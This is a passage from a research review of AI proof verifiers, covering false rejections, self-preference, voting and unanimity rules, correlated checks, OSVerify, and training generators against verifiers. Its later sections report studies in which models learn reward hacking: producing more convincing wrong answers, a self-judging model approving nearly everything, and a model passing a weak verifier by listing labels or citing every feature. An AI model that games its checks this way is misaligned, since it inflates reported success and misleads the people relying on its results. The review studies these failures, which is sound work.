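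A second benchmark from the same team fixes the last two problems but is smaller. It consists of 16 AI-written proofs from a later round of First Proof, selected because all of a proof's referees agreed either that it needed major revision or that it was essentially flawless. Thirteen are flawed, and the referees' reports describe 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 had to describe each error correctly and could search the web to check definitions and citations. In one run, it found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it checked them module by module.

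### Sound proofs that verifiers reject

A verifier that labels a sound proof as flawed also makes a false statement, and a reader may abandon a correct result because of it. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or an unimportant choice of notation as a real error.

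Sun's examples show that some pedantic objections are right on a literal reading. The step-level method failed to accept three valid proofs. Two of them answered a question about a positive semi-definite matrix and inverted its diagonal entries, which by definition may be zero and so may have no inverse. Experts in the field saw no problem because they assume that the matrices in this setting have positive diagonals. The third proof relied on a similar convention, that a certain group could be represented by matrices. The verifier accepted that proof once it received the problem's initial conditions and a reference solution.

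In a loop, an objection like this may do little harm, because the generator can state the assumption and move on. It does more harm when the generator can't satisfy the verifier, or when trivial objections hide a serious one. Asking for a verdict on every step seems to make this problem worse. On LemmaBench's February 2026 lemmas, GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own proofs when it judged each as a whole, but only 55 when every step had to pass. Peyronnet and colleagues think the step-by-step standard is too strict, because the judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a human reader would ignore.

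False complaints also appear in reports on flawed proofs. In Barkallah and colleagues' refereed set, about a quarter of the errors that GPT-5.5 reported matched nothing in the referees' reports, whichever way it read the proofs. A formal proof checker does not remove the problem if a model still has to translate the prose. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check prose proofs. Of 56 fully correct proofs from its user studies, the system marked 11 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, although it rarely passed a bad proof.

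### Leniency towards one's own proofs

Many loops use the same model to write and check proofs, which would be a mistake if models favour their own work. The evidence from QED's development and from the test in a simplified formal language was mixed. Larger tests on ordinary prose suggest that some models have this bias, but that it is fairly small.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models grade proofs from their own model family more generously than the quality of the proofs justifies. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs. After accounting for the expert scores, the largest bias toward a judge's own family was 0.033, for Gemini, and the others were close to zero or negative. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the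 only model that both wrote and graded proofs. The other same-family pairings were between different models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weaker evidence about whether a model favors its own proofs.

General leniency was a much bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on average, and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, compared with 67.7% for the experts.

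The April 2026 round of LemmaBench points the same way. Each model judged its own proofs of 120 lemmas and those of the others:

| Judge | GPT-5.5's proofs accepted (%) | Gemini 3.1's proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 | 44.2 |

DeepSeek-R1, which wrote neither set, accepted GPT-5.5's proofs 7.5 points more often than Gemini's. If we take that as the real difference in quality, GPT-5.5 favoured its own proofs by 2.5 points, or three lemmas, and Gemini favoured its own by about 11 points, or 13 lemmas. These estimates are rough because no experts have marked the proofs and DeepSeek-R1 is not an ideal judge. But the choice of judge clearly mattered more than authorship, since Gemini accepted 30 more of GPT-5.5's proofs than GPT-5.5 did. In the February round, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted fewer of its own proofs than of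 either other model's.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that all but one of the models they tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. A model can do this without being biased in its own favour, because it is likely to miss an error for the same reason that it made it. This lower accuracy was one reason *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), a study of proof style, used problems with known answers. Given the answer, the open model gpt-oss-120b could filter out bad solutions fairly well. It judged 93.5% of 200 solutions correctly, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after people had resolved the disagreements.

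Studies of other tasks give some reason to expect that verifiers will favour their own proofs more as the proofs get longer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on coding and health questions, judges favoured their own answers more when the answers were longer, possibly because long answers are harder to evaluate. The preference was also stronger when the judge identified an answer as its own. Running the verifier in a fresh context hides the reasoning behind a proof, but the model may still recognise its own writing style.

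## Repeated checks and the rule for accepting a proof

No verifier tested so far is accurate enough for a single verdict to settle whether a proof is correct, so most loops check each proof several times and use an acceptance rule to combine the verdicts into one decision. The reliability of that decision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidate proofs that are correct.

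### The share of accepted proofs that are correct

Let p be the base rate, T the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. Among all candidates, a share pT is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F is flawed and accepted. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had T = 0.789 and F = 0.267. If it checks 1,000 proofs and half are correct, it accepts about 395 valid proofs and 134 flawed ones, so 75% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 79 valid proofs and 240 flawed ones, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls to 25%.

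| Base rate | Accepted proofs that are correct, GPT-5.5 | Accepted proofs that are correct, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% |

With the same verifier, most accepted proofs can thus be correct on problems that the generator often solves but wrong on the hard problems that it rarely solves, where a reader most needs the check.

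Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by T/F, which is about 3 for GPT-5.5. Going from a base rate of 10% to 90% confidence requires raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If GPT-5.5 still accepted 78.9% of valid proofs, its false acceptance rate would have to fall below 1% to reach that factor.

VerifierBench consists of hard cases, so the table is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary batch of proofs. But the base rate affects any verifier that sometimes accepts flawed proofs. When fewer candidates are valid, a larger share of the proofs it accepts will be flawed.

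### Majority vote and unanimity

Under a majority vote, a proof passes if more than half of the checks accept it. Under unanimity, one rejection is enough to fail it. The two rules can have opposite effects on the same verifier. Suppose that each check has a 30% chance of noticing the error in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid one. If the checks are independent, nine of them give these results:

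| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 95% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | over 99.9% |
| All nine must accept | 96% | 63% |

The majority vote makes the verifier worse at catching this error because most checks miss it. Requiring every check to pass catches the error if one check finds it, but also rejects a valid proof if one check mistakenly reports an error.

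Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call the unanimity rule pessimistic verification. They are a different team from Huang and Yang, whose pipeline required five passes. They argue that a rejection is more informative than an acceptance because current models usually give sound reasons before pointing to an error. On 300 olympiad proofs, adding checks barely changed their verifier's performance under majority vote but steadily improved it under unanimity.

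*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that majority voting had a slightly negative effect on answers to a standard set of mathematics problems. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but raised the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%.

Huang and colleagues also found that using the extra checks on parts of a proof works better than rereading the whole proof. Their progressive method checks the whole proof first. If it finds no error, it splits the proof in half and checks each half closely, then splits again, stopping as soon as any check reports an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, the method rejected 81.6% of flawed proofs, up from about 66% (inferred from the published scores), but accepted only 85.0% of valid proofs, down from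 91.7%.

Some of that fall may come from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reread proofs that the graders had given full marks and the verifier had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips, and two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Requiring unanimity therefore suits a verifier whose objections are usually valid. The team did not check in the same way the proofs that both the graders and the verifier had passed, so false acceptance may also be more common than the scores suggest.

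A further experiment used the rule in a verify-and-refine loop. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the 2025 IMO problems, and the team marked the final proofs by hand. The model scored 13 points out of 42 when it wrote each proof once. With a loop of 12 whole-proof checks, it scored 17 and used about ten times as many tokens. With the progressive version, it scored 22 and used somewhat fewer tokens than with the 12-check loop. The team counted tokens until the loop accepted a proof, so these final proofs had apparently all passed. Yet none of the six proofs from the 12-check loop earned full marks, and the solutions to Problems 2 and 6 earned nothing.

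Huang and Yang reported that an older Gemini model produced five complete solutions with only five checks per proof. Either the prompts made a big difference or the two teams graded by different standards.

### Checks that repeat the same mistake

Twelve checks can all miss an error because they are not independent. The clearest measurement of this comes from Kong and colleagues, who ran their trained verifier eight times on each of 94 held-out proofs and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks.

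| | One check | Eight checks, if independent | Eight checks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 0.0008% | 15.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The middle column is the first column raised to the eighth power. If the checks had been independent, the rule would have accepted about one flawed proof in 128,000, but it would also have rejected four out of five valid ones. In practice, the rule lowered both acceptance rates by much less.

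A simple model fits the figures for flawed proofs. Suppose that 15% of them contain an error that the verifier never detects, and that each check catches the errors in the other 85% about nine times in ten. One check then accepts roughly 23% of all flawed proofs. Eight checks catch practically all the detectable errors but still accept the 15%, and more checks would not lower that figure. Real proofs won't divide so neatly, but most of the flawed proofs that pass one check must nearly always pass.

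The same repetition means that a valid proof that passes one check will probably pass all eight, so requiring unanimity lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only two percentage points. The rule is worth using here, but most accepted proofs can still be wrong when few candidates are correct. If one candidate in ten is correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 28% with one check to 37% with eight.

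Research on panels of model judges has a convenient way to express this overlap. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones, a formula used in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, so they were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. On the simple model above, the correlation for Kong and colleagues' flawed proofs is about 0.59, and their eight checks are worth 1.6 independent ones.

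A panel of different models can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges that compared pairs of answers and found that their votes provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither of these panels judged proofs, but at the 2026 IMO, a panel of models from three other companies overrated much the same proofs as NVIDIA's own verifiers did.

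### DeepSeek's search with 64 checks

Shao and colleagues applied unanimity on a far larger scale in the search behind DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results. One model both writes and checks the proofs:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and produces 64 analyses of each.
2. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that report issues.
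4. The model writes one revised proof for every pair, and these revisions update the pool.
5. The search returns to step 2. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Step 1 takes 4,096 analyses. Each round can then produce 512 revised proofs, and if each revision gets 64 analyses, a full run needs more than half a million analyses in total.

As in DeepSeek's automatic labelling, many checks can catch an error that one check usually misses. But if each check has a 1% chance of raising a false complaint about a valid proof, that proof has only a 53% chance of passing all 64. Losing some valid proofs this way is acceptable because the search produces hundreds of proofs, and a revision can reword whatever provoked a false complaint.

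The rule also makes clear when the system should report failure. If no proof has passed all the checks after 16 rounds, the search still has a highest-scoring proof, but there is no basis for presenting it as verified.

Shao and colleagues write that the proofs for the 20 contest problems the system fully solved each passed all 64 checks. They do not say whether any proof for the other four problems did. Even if none did, four problems are too few to show that the rule reliably rejects flawed proofs. A rule that accepted a flawed proof on half of the problems the system couldn't solve would still have a 1 in 16 chance of accepting none on four such problems.

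### Searching until a proof passes

The search increases both the number of checks and the number of chances to accept a flawed proof. Suppose a strict rule accepts 80% of valid proofs and 1% of flawed ones, and a system uses it on 100 problems. On 50 of them, half of the generator's proofs are valid, and it cannot solve the other 50.

With one attempt per problem, the system accepts about 20 valid proofs and, on average, fewer than one flawed proof. About 96% of its claims of success are true, and for most of the problems it reports that it found no proof. Now let it make up to 500 attempts per problem and stop at the first accepted proof. It solves nearly all of the first 50 problems. But the chance that at least one of 500 flawed proofs passes is

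$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%,$$

so it also returns an accepted proof for nearly all of the 50 problems it can't solve. Only about half of its claims are now true, although neither the verifier nor the rule has changed. The extra attempts turned almost every admission of failure into a false claim of success.

The calculation assumes that every flawed proof is equally likely to pass, so it overstates the benefit of extra checks. A false acceptance rate of 1% may mean that one flawed proof in a hundred contains a kind of error that the verifier always misses, however many checks it runs. A long search on an unsolvable problem will eventually produce a proof with that kind of error and stop when the verifier accepts it. The loop's feedback can speed this up, because the generator removes the flaws that the verifier detects and leaves those it misses.

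*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) made the general point before these proof systems existed: with an imperfect verifier, a larger compute budget cannot separate false passes from true ones. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, work out how the problem grows with difficulty. Assume that a verifier accepts every correct solution and a share ε of wrong ones. On a problem where one attempt in N passes, their definitions imply that the share of passing solutions that are wrong is

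$$\frac{(N-1)\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

for N up to 1/ε. With ε = 5%, this is about 5% when every second attempt passes and 37% when one in eight does. When only one in 20 passes, it reaches 100%, because a generator that never solves the problem would get that many passes from the verifier's errors alone.

Rao and colleagues then had human experts re-mark solutions that their verifier had passed on general mathematics problems. Of the passing solutions, 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The error rate rises with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but more slowly. Model judges that re-marked the solutions found the same trend but at most half as many errors. A claim that a proof "passed verification" therefore means little without the number of candidates that failed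 first.

### OSVerify: one agent proposes errors, another validates them

If repeating the same check stops helping, one option is to divide the work of checking differently. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, do this in OSVerify, a system released in October 2026. They assume that human experts will read every proof that passes. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so losing one is costly, but experts have little time to spend on flawed ones. The team therefore aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a cap τ:

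$$\max\ \Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{invalid})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{valid})\le\tau.$$

The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is

$$1+\frac{(1-p)F}{pT},$$

which is one divided by the share of accepted proofs that are correct. With GPT-5.5's VerifierBench rates and a base rate of 10%, an expert would read about four proofs to find one that is right.

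OSVerify relies on the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, an account by one of its developers, compares it to the way a human referee first suspects a step and then checks whether the fault is real and fatal. The first agent, the proposer, looks for faults:

1. It splits the proof in two at a natural boundary and splits those parts again, unless a part is too small to divide. With two levels of splitting, this gives up to seven pieces to examine, including the whole proof.
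2. For each piece, it lists possible errors. It always has the full proof in view, so it can notice when a later step misuses an earlier result.
3. For each possible error, it quotes the passage, explains what is wrong and describes how the fault would defeat the proof.

The proposer's prompt tells it to lean towards reporting a gap if the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The second agent, the validator, receives the full proof and one proposed error. Its prompt tells it to lean the other way and warns that a false rejection is worse than a missed error. The validator must restate the exact claim being disputed, check that any counterexample meets all of the claim's assumptions, and label the proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error. The proof's score is the largest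 share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives, and the system rejects the proof if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

One flawed solution in the test data, which human annotators had originally marked as valid, shows what the two agents have to do. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the claim that every cut must then run all the way across. Suppose the proposer's counterexample is a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is split in two by a vertical cut, which stops in the middle of the square. The validator has to check that no three of these rectangles share a corner. This is true because the cut ends partway along the top rectangle's side. The counterexample is therefore legitimate, and the error is substantial because the rest of the solution depends on the claim.

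DeepSeek's meta-verification also checks reported errors, but OSVerify rejects a proof with even one confirmed error, regardless of how many readings were favourable.

### OSVerify compared with voting

Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected using gpt-oss-120b, with false rejections capped at 5%. The voting method collects 16 verdicts on the whole proof and uses whichever threshold works best, so a simple majority is one of the thresholds it can choose.

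| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Unanimity over 16 checks | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Voting with the best threshold | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means the method rejected too many valid proofs to meet the cap, so the team replaced it with a rule that accepts every proof. This explains why unanimity did poorly here but well for Huang and colleagues. They tolerated a false rejection rate of about 15%, which is more than this test allows, to catch more errors.

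More votes did not bring the voting method up to OSVerify's level. Going from 16 to 64 verdicts changed the voting method's result on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7% in a separate run and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify also did better when both methods had the same token budget, so its advantage does not come only from more computation.

If 10% of the proofs are valid, the Putnam100 figures imply that an expert would read about 6.8 proofs for each valid one after voting, 3.8 after OSVerify and 2.0 after OSVerify with the trained validator. These estimates assume that each method uses the full 5% allowance for false rejections.

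The Putnam100 results need some caution. The benchmark's valid proofs are official solutions written by people, while its invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could gain from recognising polished human writing. The trained validator had also practised on official Putnam solutions, and training helped most on Putnam100. Hard2Verify provides better evidence for the method, because models wrote both its valid and invalid solutions. Training did not help there, but the untrained OSVerify still beat voting by 15.5 points.

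The sets are also small, with 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs. A 5% cap therefore allows only one or two false rejections, and a single proof can determine the threshold. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for the main results on the test proofs. They also ran a fairer test on Putnam100, with thresholds set on 100 other valid solutions. With a 5% target for false rejections, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting could meet the target only by rejecting no proofs.

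The validator can also work with other methods of finding errors. Adding it to the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues raised the rejection rate for Hard2Verify's invalid proofs from 89.6% to 94.4% under the 5% cap, and from 0 to 92.6% with no false rejections allowed. The second increase is less impressive than it looks, because without the validator, one persistent false complaint about a valid proof is enough to produce the zero.

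OSVerify's cap limits false rejections, but the trained system still accepted 37.7% of invalid proofs on FirstProof-Eval, which covers research problems. If only 10% of the proofs it checked were valid, almost four out of five accepted proofs would be flawed. The standard for that set is also lenient, since the validator must treat a gap as minor if the proof states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, even if the missing argument is difficult. A pass is therefore a good reason for an expert to read a proof, but not for a system to announce it as complete.

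If no expert checks the final proofs, it would make more sense to cap false acceptance and tolerate the loss of some valid proofs. Liu describes how false lemmas accumulate and ruin the run when research agents with a weak verifier build on their own accepted lemmas. Lowering OSVerify's threshold makes it stricter, but no threshold will reject a proof if the proposer never raises a substantial error. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly everything useful that the proposer found, and the system still accepted about 15% of the invalid solutions.

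## What happens when a generator is trained against its verifier

Tests such as VerifierBench measure how often a verifier accepts flawed proofs from generators that never trained against it. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts, so those error rates may no longer apply once training begins. Even without training, a long search can find flawed proofs that the verifier accepts, but training can teach the generator to write them on the first attempt.

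Suppose 1% of a generator's proofs of a hard problem are valid, 4% contain an error that the verifier always misses, and the other 95% contain errors that it catches. Valid proofs and undetected flawed ones earn the same reward, so suppose also that training makes both more common by the same factor, until no rejected proofs are left.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 1% | 20% |
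| Flawed proofs that the verifier accepts | 4% | 80% |
| Flawed proofs that the verifier rejects | 95% | 0% |
| False acceptance rate | 4% | 100% |

After training, the generator is much better at the problem, and one in five accepted proofs is correct, the same as before. But the loop used to reject 95 of every 100 attempts, and now it accepts a false proof in 80 of them. The false acceptance rate rose from 4% to 100%, although the verifier didn't change.

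*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment with the same structure. A model has to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A response with only that pair correct gets the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward does not favor working out the rest.

### Better answers or more convincing errors

Let a be the share of a generator's outputs that are correct. With T and F as before for the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts, its pass rate is

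$$aT+(1-a)F.$$

Training can increase the pass rate by raising a, which is the aim, or by raising F. A developer can't tell which has happened from the pass rate alone, so they need a test of correctness that the training doesn't use.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against its own judgments on school mathematics problems with known answers. The model answered each problem several times and judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, the share of answers that passed this self-check had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

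Since the model judged itself, it might have become a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess 128 answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the errors had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so padding does not explain the increase. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's scores were not inflated.

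The same errors also got past judges that were not used in training. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When such a panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. Requiring unanimity can reject many flawed proofs from an ordinary generator, but training can concentrate a generator's errors in the kinds that all the judges tend to miss.

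These figures come from unusually favourable conditions for exploitation. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)F-a(1-T)\le 1-a.$$

When the model could reason before answering, it started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. The result also varied by chance. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. But the bound suggests that the danger is greatest on problems the generator rarely solves, where overclaiming is already most common.

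A stricter verifier can remove the incentive if it tests the right property. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model must find a rule that explains labelled examples, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier checks only that the output gives the examples their correct labels, so a model can pass by listing the labels. A strict verifier renames the trains before checking, so a real rule still passes but a list fails. The team trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. With the weak verifier, a gap between the weak and strict scores appeared midway through training and kept growing. With the strict one, the gap stayed near zero.

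Listing examples resembles the small-case argument that models often gave on the USAMO. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut more often on harder puzzles, with 40 cases in the easier half of their difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini also used it more at higher reasoning settings, with no cases at the lowest setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest.

### When one model plays both roles

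Training one model as both generator and verifier adds another way for the reward to rise. Let P(g, v) be the pass rate of generator g under verifier v, with 0 for the versions before training and 1 for those after it. The change in pass rate splits into two parts:

$$P(g_1,v_1)-P(g_0,v_0)=\underbrace{P(g_1,v_0)-P(g_0,v_0)}_{\text{change in the proofs}}+\underbrace{P(g_1,v_1)-P(g_1,v_0)}_{\text{change in the verifier}}.$$

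If the original verifier passes 30% of the old proofs and 35% of the new ones, but the trained verifier passes 90% of the new ones, then 55 points of the 60-point rise in the pass rate come from the verifier becoming more lenient. Even the remaining 5 points may come from more convincing errors.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed what looks like this kind of drift. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits or bans on certain words. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist. The model being trained wrote a response, judged whether it met each item, and was rewarded based on its own verdicts. A separate program could check the real constraints, but they did not use it in training.

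On IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues call the failure "always-yes collapse", because the model approves nearly every item whether or not the response satisfies it. They give two reasons why this is likely when the generator and verifier share a model. The verifier may rate too highly the same responses the generator produces most easily. Also, an update that makes the verdicts more lenient raises the reward just as well as one that improves the responses.

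Their remedy has three parts:

- The model judges every checklist item several times, to reduce the noise in the reward.
- It also trains on items with known labels, and on its own recent responses where its verdicts clearly favour one side.
- A penalty lowers its tendency to approve items in responses that failed overall but still received some approving votes.

With all three parts and eight judgments per item, the score reached 77.0%, a small improvement. These runs lasted only 100 steps, too short to show whether the remedy would have prevented the collapse at step 400. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier, the score was almost unchanged at 73.8% after 200 steps. With a separate, stronger model as the verifier, it rose to 85.0% after 500. Keeping the verifier fixed avoided the collapse here, but the model needed a stronger verifier to improve much.

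None of this was tested on proofs. A proof verifier has to judge how steps depend on one another, which is harder than checking a word limit, and the size of the collapse may be different for proofs. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. DeepSeek alternates between training the verifier and training the generator. This gives each phase a separate goal, which should reduce the danger, but later verifiers learn from labels that earlier versions produced.

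### Which verifier errors training exploits

Only some verifier errors grow under training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of rewards from imperfect verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

A verifier with random errors gives valid proofs an average reward of T and flawed proofs an average reward of F. GRPO compares each response with the average for its group, so training depends on the difference T − F, which was 0.52 for GPT-5.5 on VerifierBench. If GPT-5.5's errors were random, they would, in the simplest model, roughly halve the speed of learning without changing its direction. Models can tolerate a lot of such noise, though the amount varies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test,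 compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the verifier accept any wrong answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. To cause this much harm, the pattern must earn enough extra reward, since a similar flaw that worked only half the time did not have this effect. The generator must also produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it.

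Proof verifiers' errors seem closer to the dangerous kind. For 15% of flawed proofs, Kong and colleagues' trained verifier accepted the proof in all eight checks, and NVIDIA's generator produced a false symmetry argument that passed all 24 judgments. These errors are predictable, and at least one occurs on proofs that a generator already writes. The 0.52 figure for GPT-5.5 therefore probably makes training against that model look safer than it would be.

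A verifier that scores each step is also vulnerable to this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a generator was trained against such a verifier. Rephrasing the generator's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of the apparent improvement was in style. They also report that the share of errors one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generators became stronger, even without any training against it.

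But Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that training against a verifier with a persistent flaw need not increase the rate of false acceptance. The verifiers were the short test suites that come with a set of programming tasks, and they accepted some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained matching copies of a small model for 400 steps, some against these tests and some against a much larger set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about 48% of the programs that passed them but failed the larger set were actually wrong. Yet the two groups' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points, and the rate of false acceptance did not grow, even when training continued to 800 steps.

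The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang thinks training selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. One possible reason is that each wrong program can earn rewards only on its own task, whereas a deceptive style of argument could earn them on many problems. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might behave differently.

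A reward can also become less accurate during training even when nobody has built a flaw into it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

For example, suppose ten attempts at a problem are all wrong, and three give the same answer while the other seven all differ. The rule gives the three matching attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so 70% of its rewards are correct. Training then makes the common answer more common. Once all ten attempts agree on it, the average reward has risen from 0.3 to 1, and none of the rewards is correct. This rule only counts matching answers and doesn't check proofs, but a verifier that misses the same errors as its generator could also reward agreement on a mistake.

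### Training on reasons that a program can score

These experiments mostly measure whether an answer is right, but a proof depends on its reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score the reasons exactly. A model explains why an access policy allows or blocks an action, given ten features such as the tool and the user's role. With only 124,416 possible situations, a program can check them all and find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards citing those features and penalises citing irrelevant ones.

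The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several imperfect verifiers for 150 steps each, while the exact program tracked the true score, which started at 0.731.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program (two runs) | 0.932 and 0.887 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision (two runs) | 1.000 and 0.988 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
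| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Exact program that misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The true scores come from 96 cases with policies the model had not trained on. The verifiers' own scores come from smaller checks during training, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, but the large differences are clear.

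The verifier in the second row doesn't penalize citing irrelevant features, so citing nearly everything always satisfies it. The model learned to do this, and its explanations got worse while the reported score approached perfection. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. A final-answer reward in mathematics has the same limitation, since it also doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

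Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it tends to score explanations above their true value. They conclude that optimistic verifiers get exploited, while pessimistic ones only weaken learning. In the table, however, the pessimistic verifier with 30% noise reduced the true score about as much as the optimistic one did. The scores it gave were also low, so a developer would have noticed a problem. The optimistic verifier gave high scores even as the explanations got worse, so it carries a much greater risk of overclaiming.

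Among verifiers equally prone to prefer the worse of two explanations, optimistic ones did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Rewarding sufficient features lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiment but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats, and the team could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

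The judge in the last row did no measurable harm, even though it was a language model. When the team audited it after the run, it usually ranked explanations correctly. This suggests testing a proof verifier by giving it pairs of proofs that experts have ranked and counting how often it ranks the worse one higher. Developers would have to repeat the test during training because the generator's proofs will change.

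### Freezing, separating and retraining the verifier

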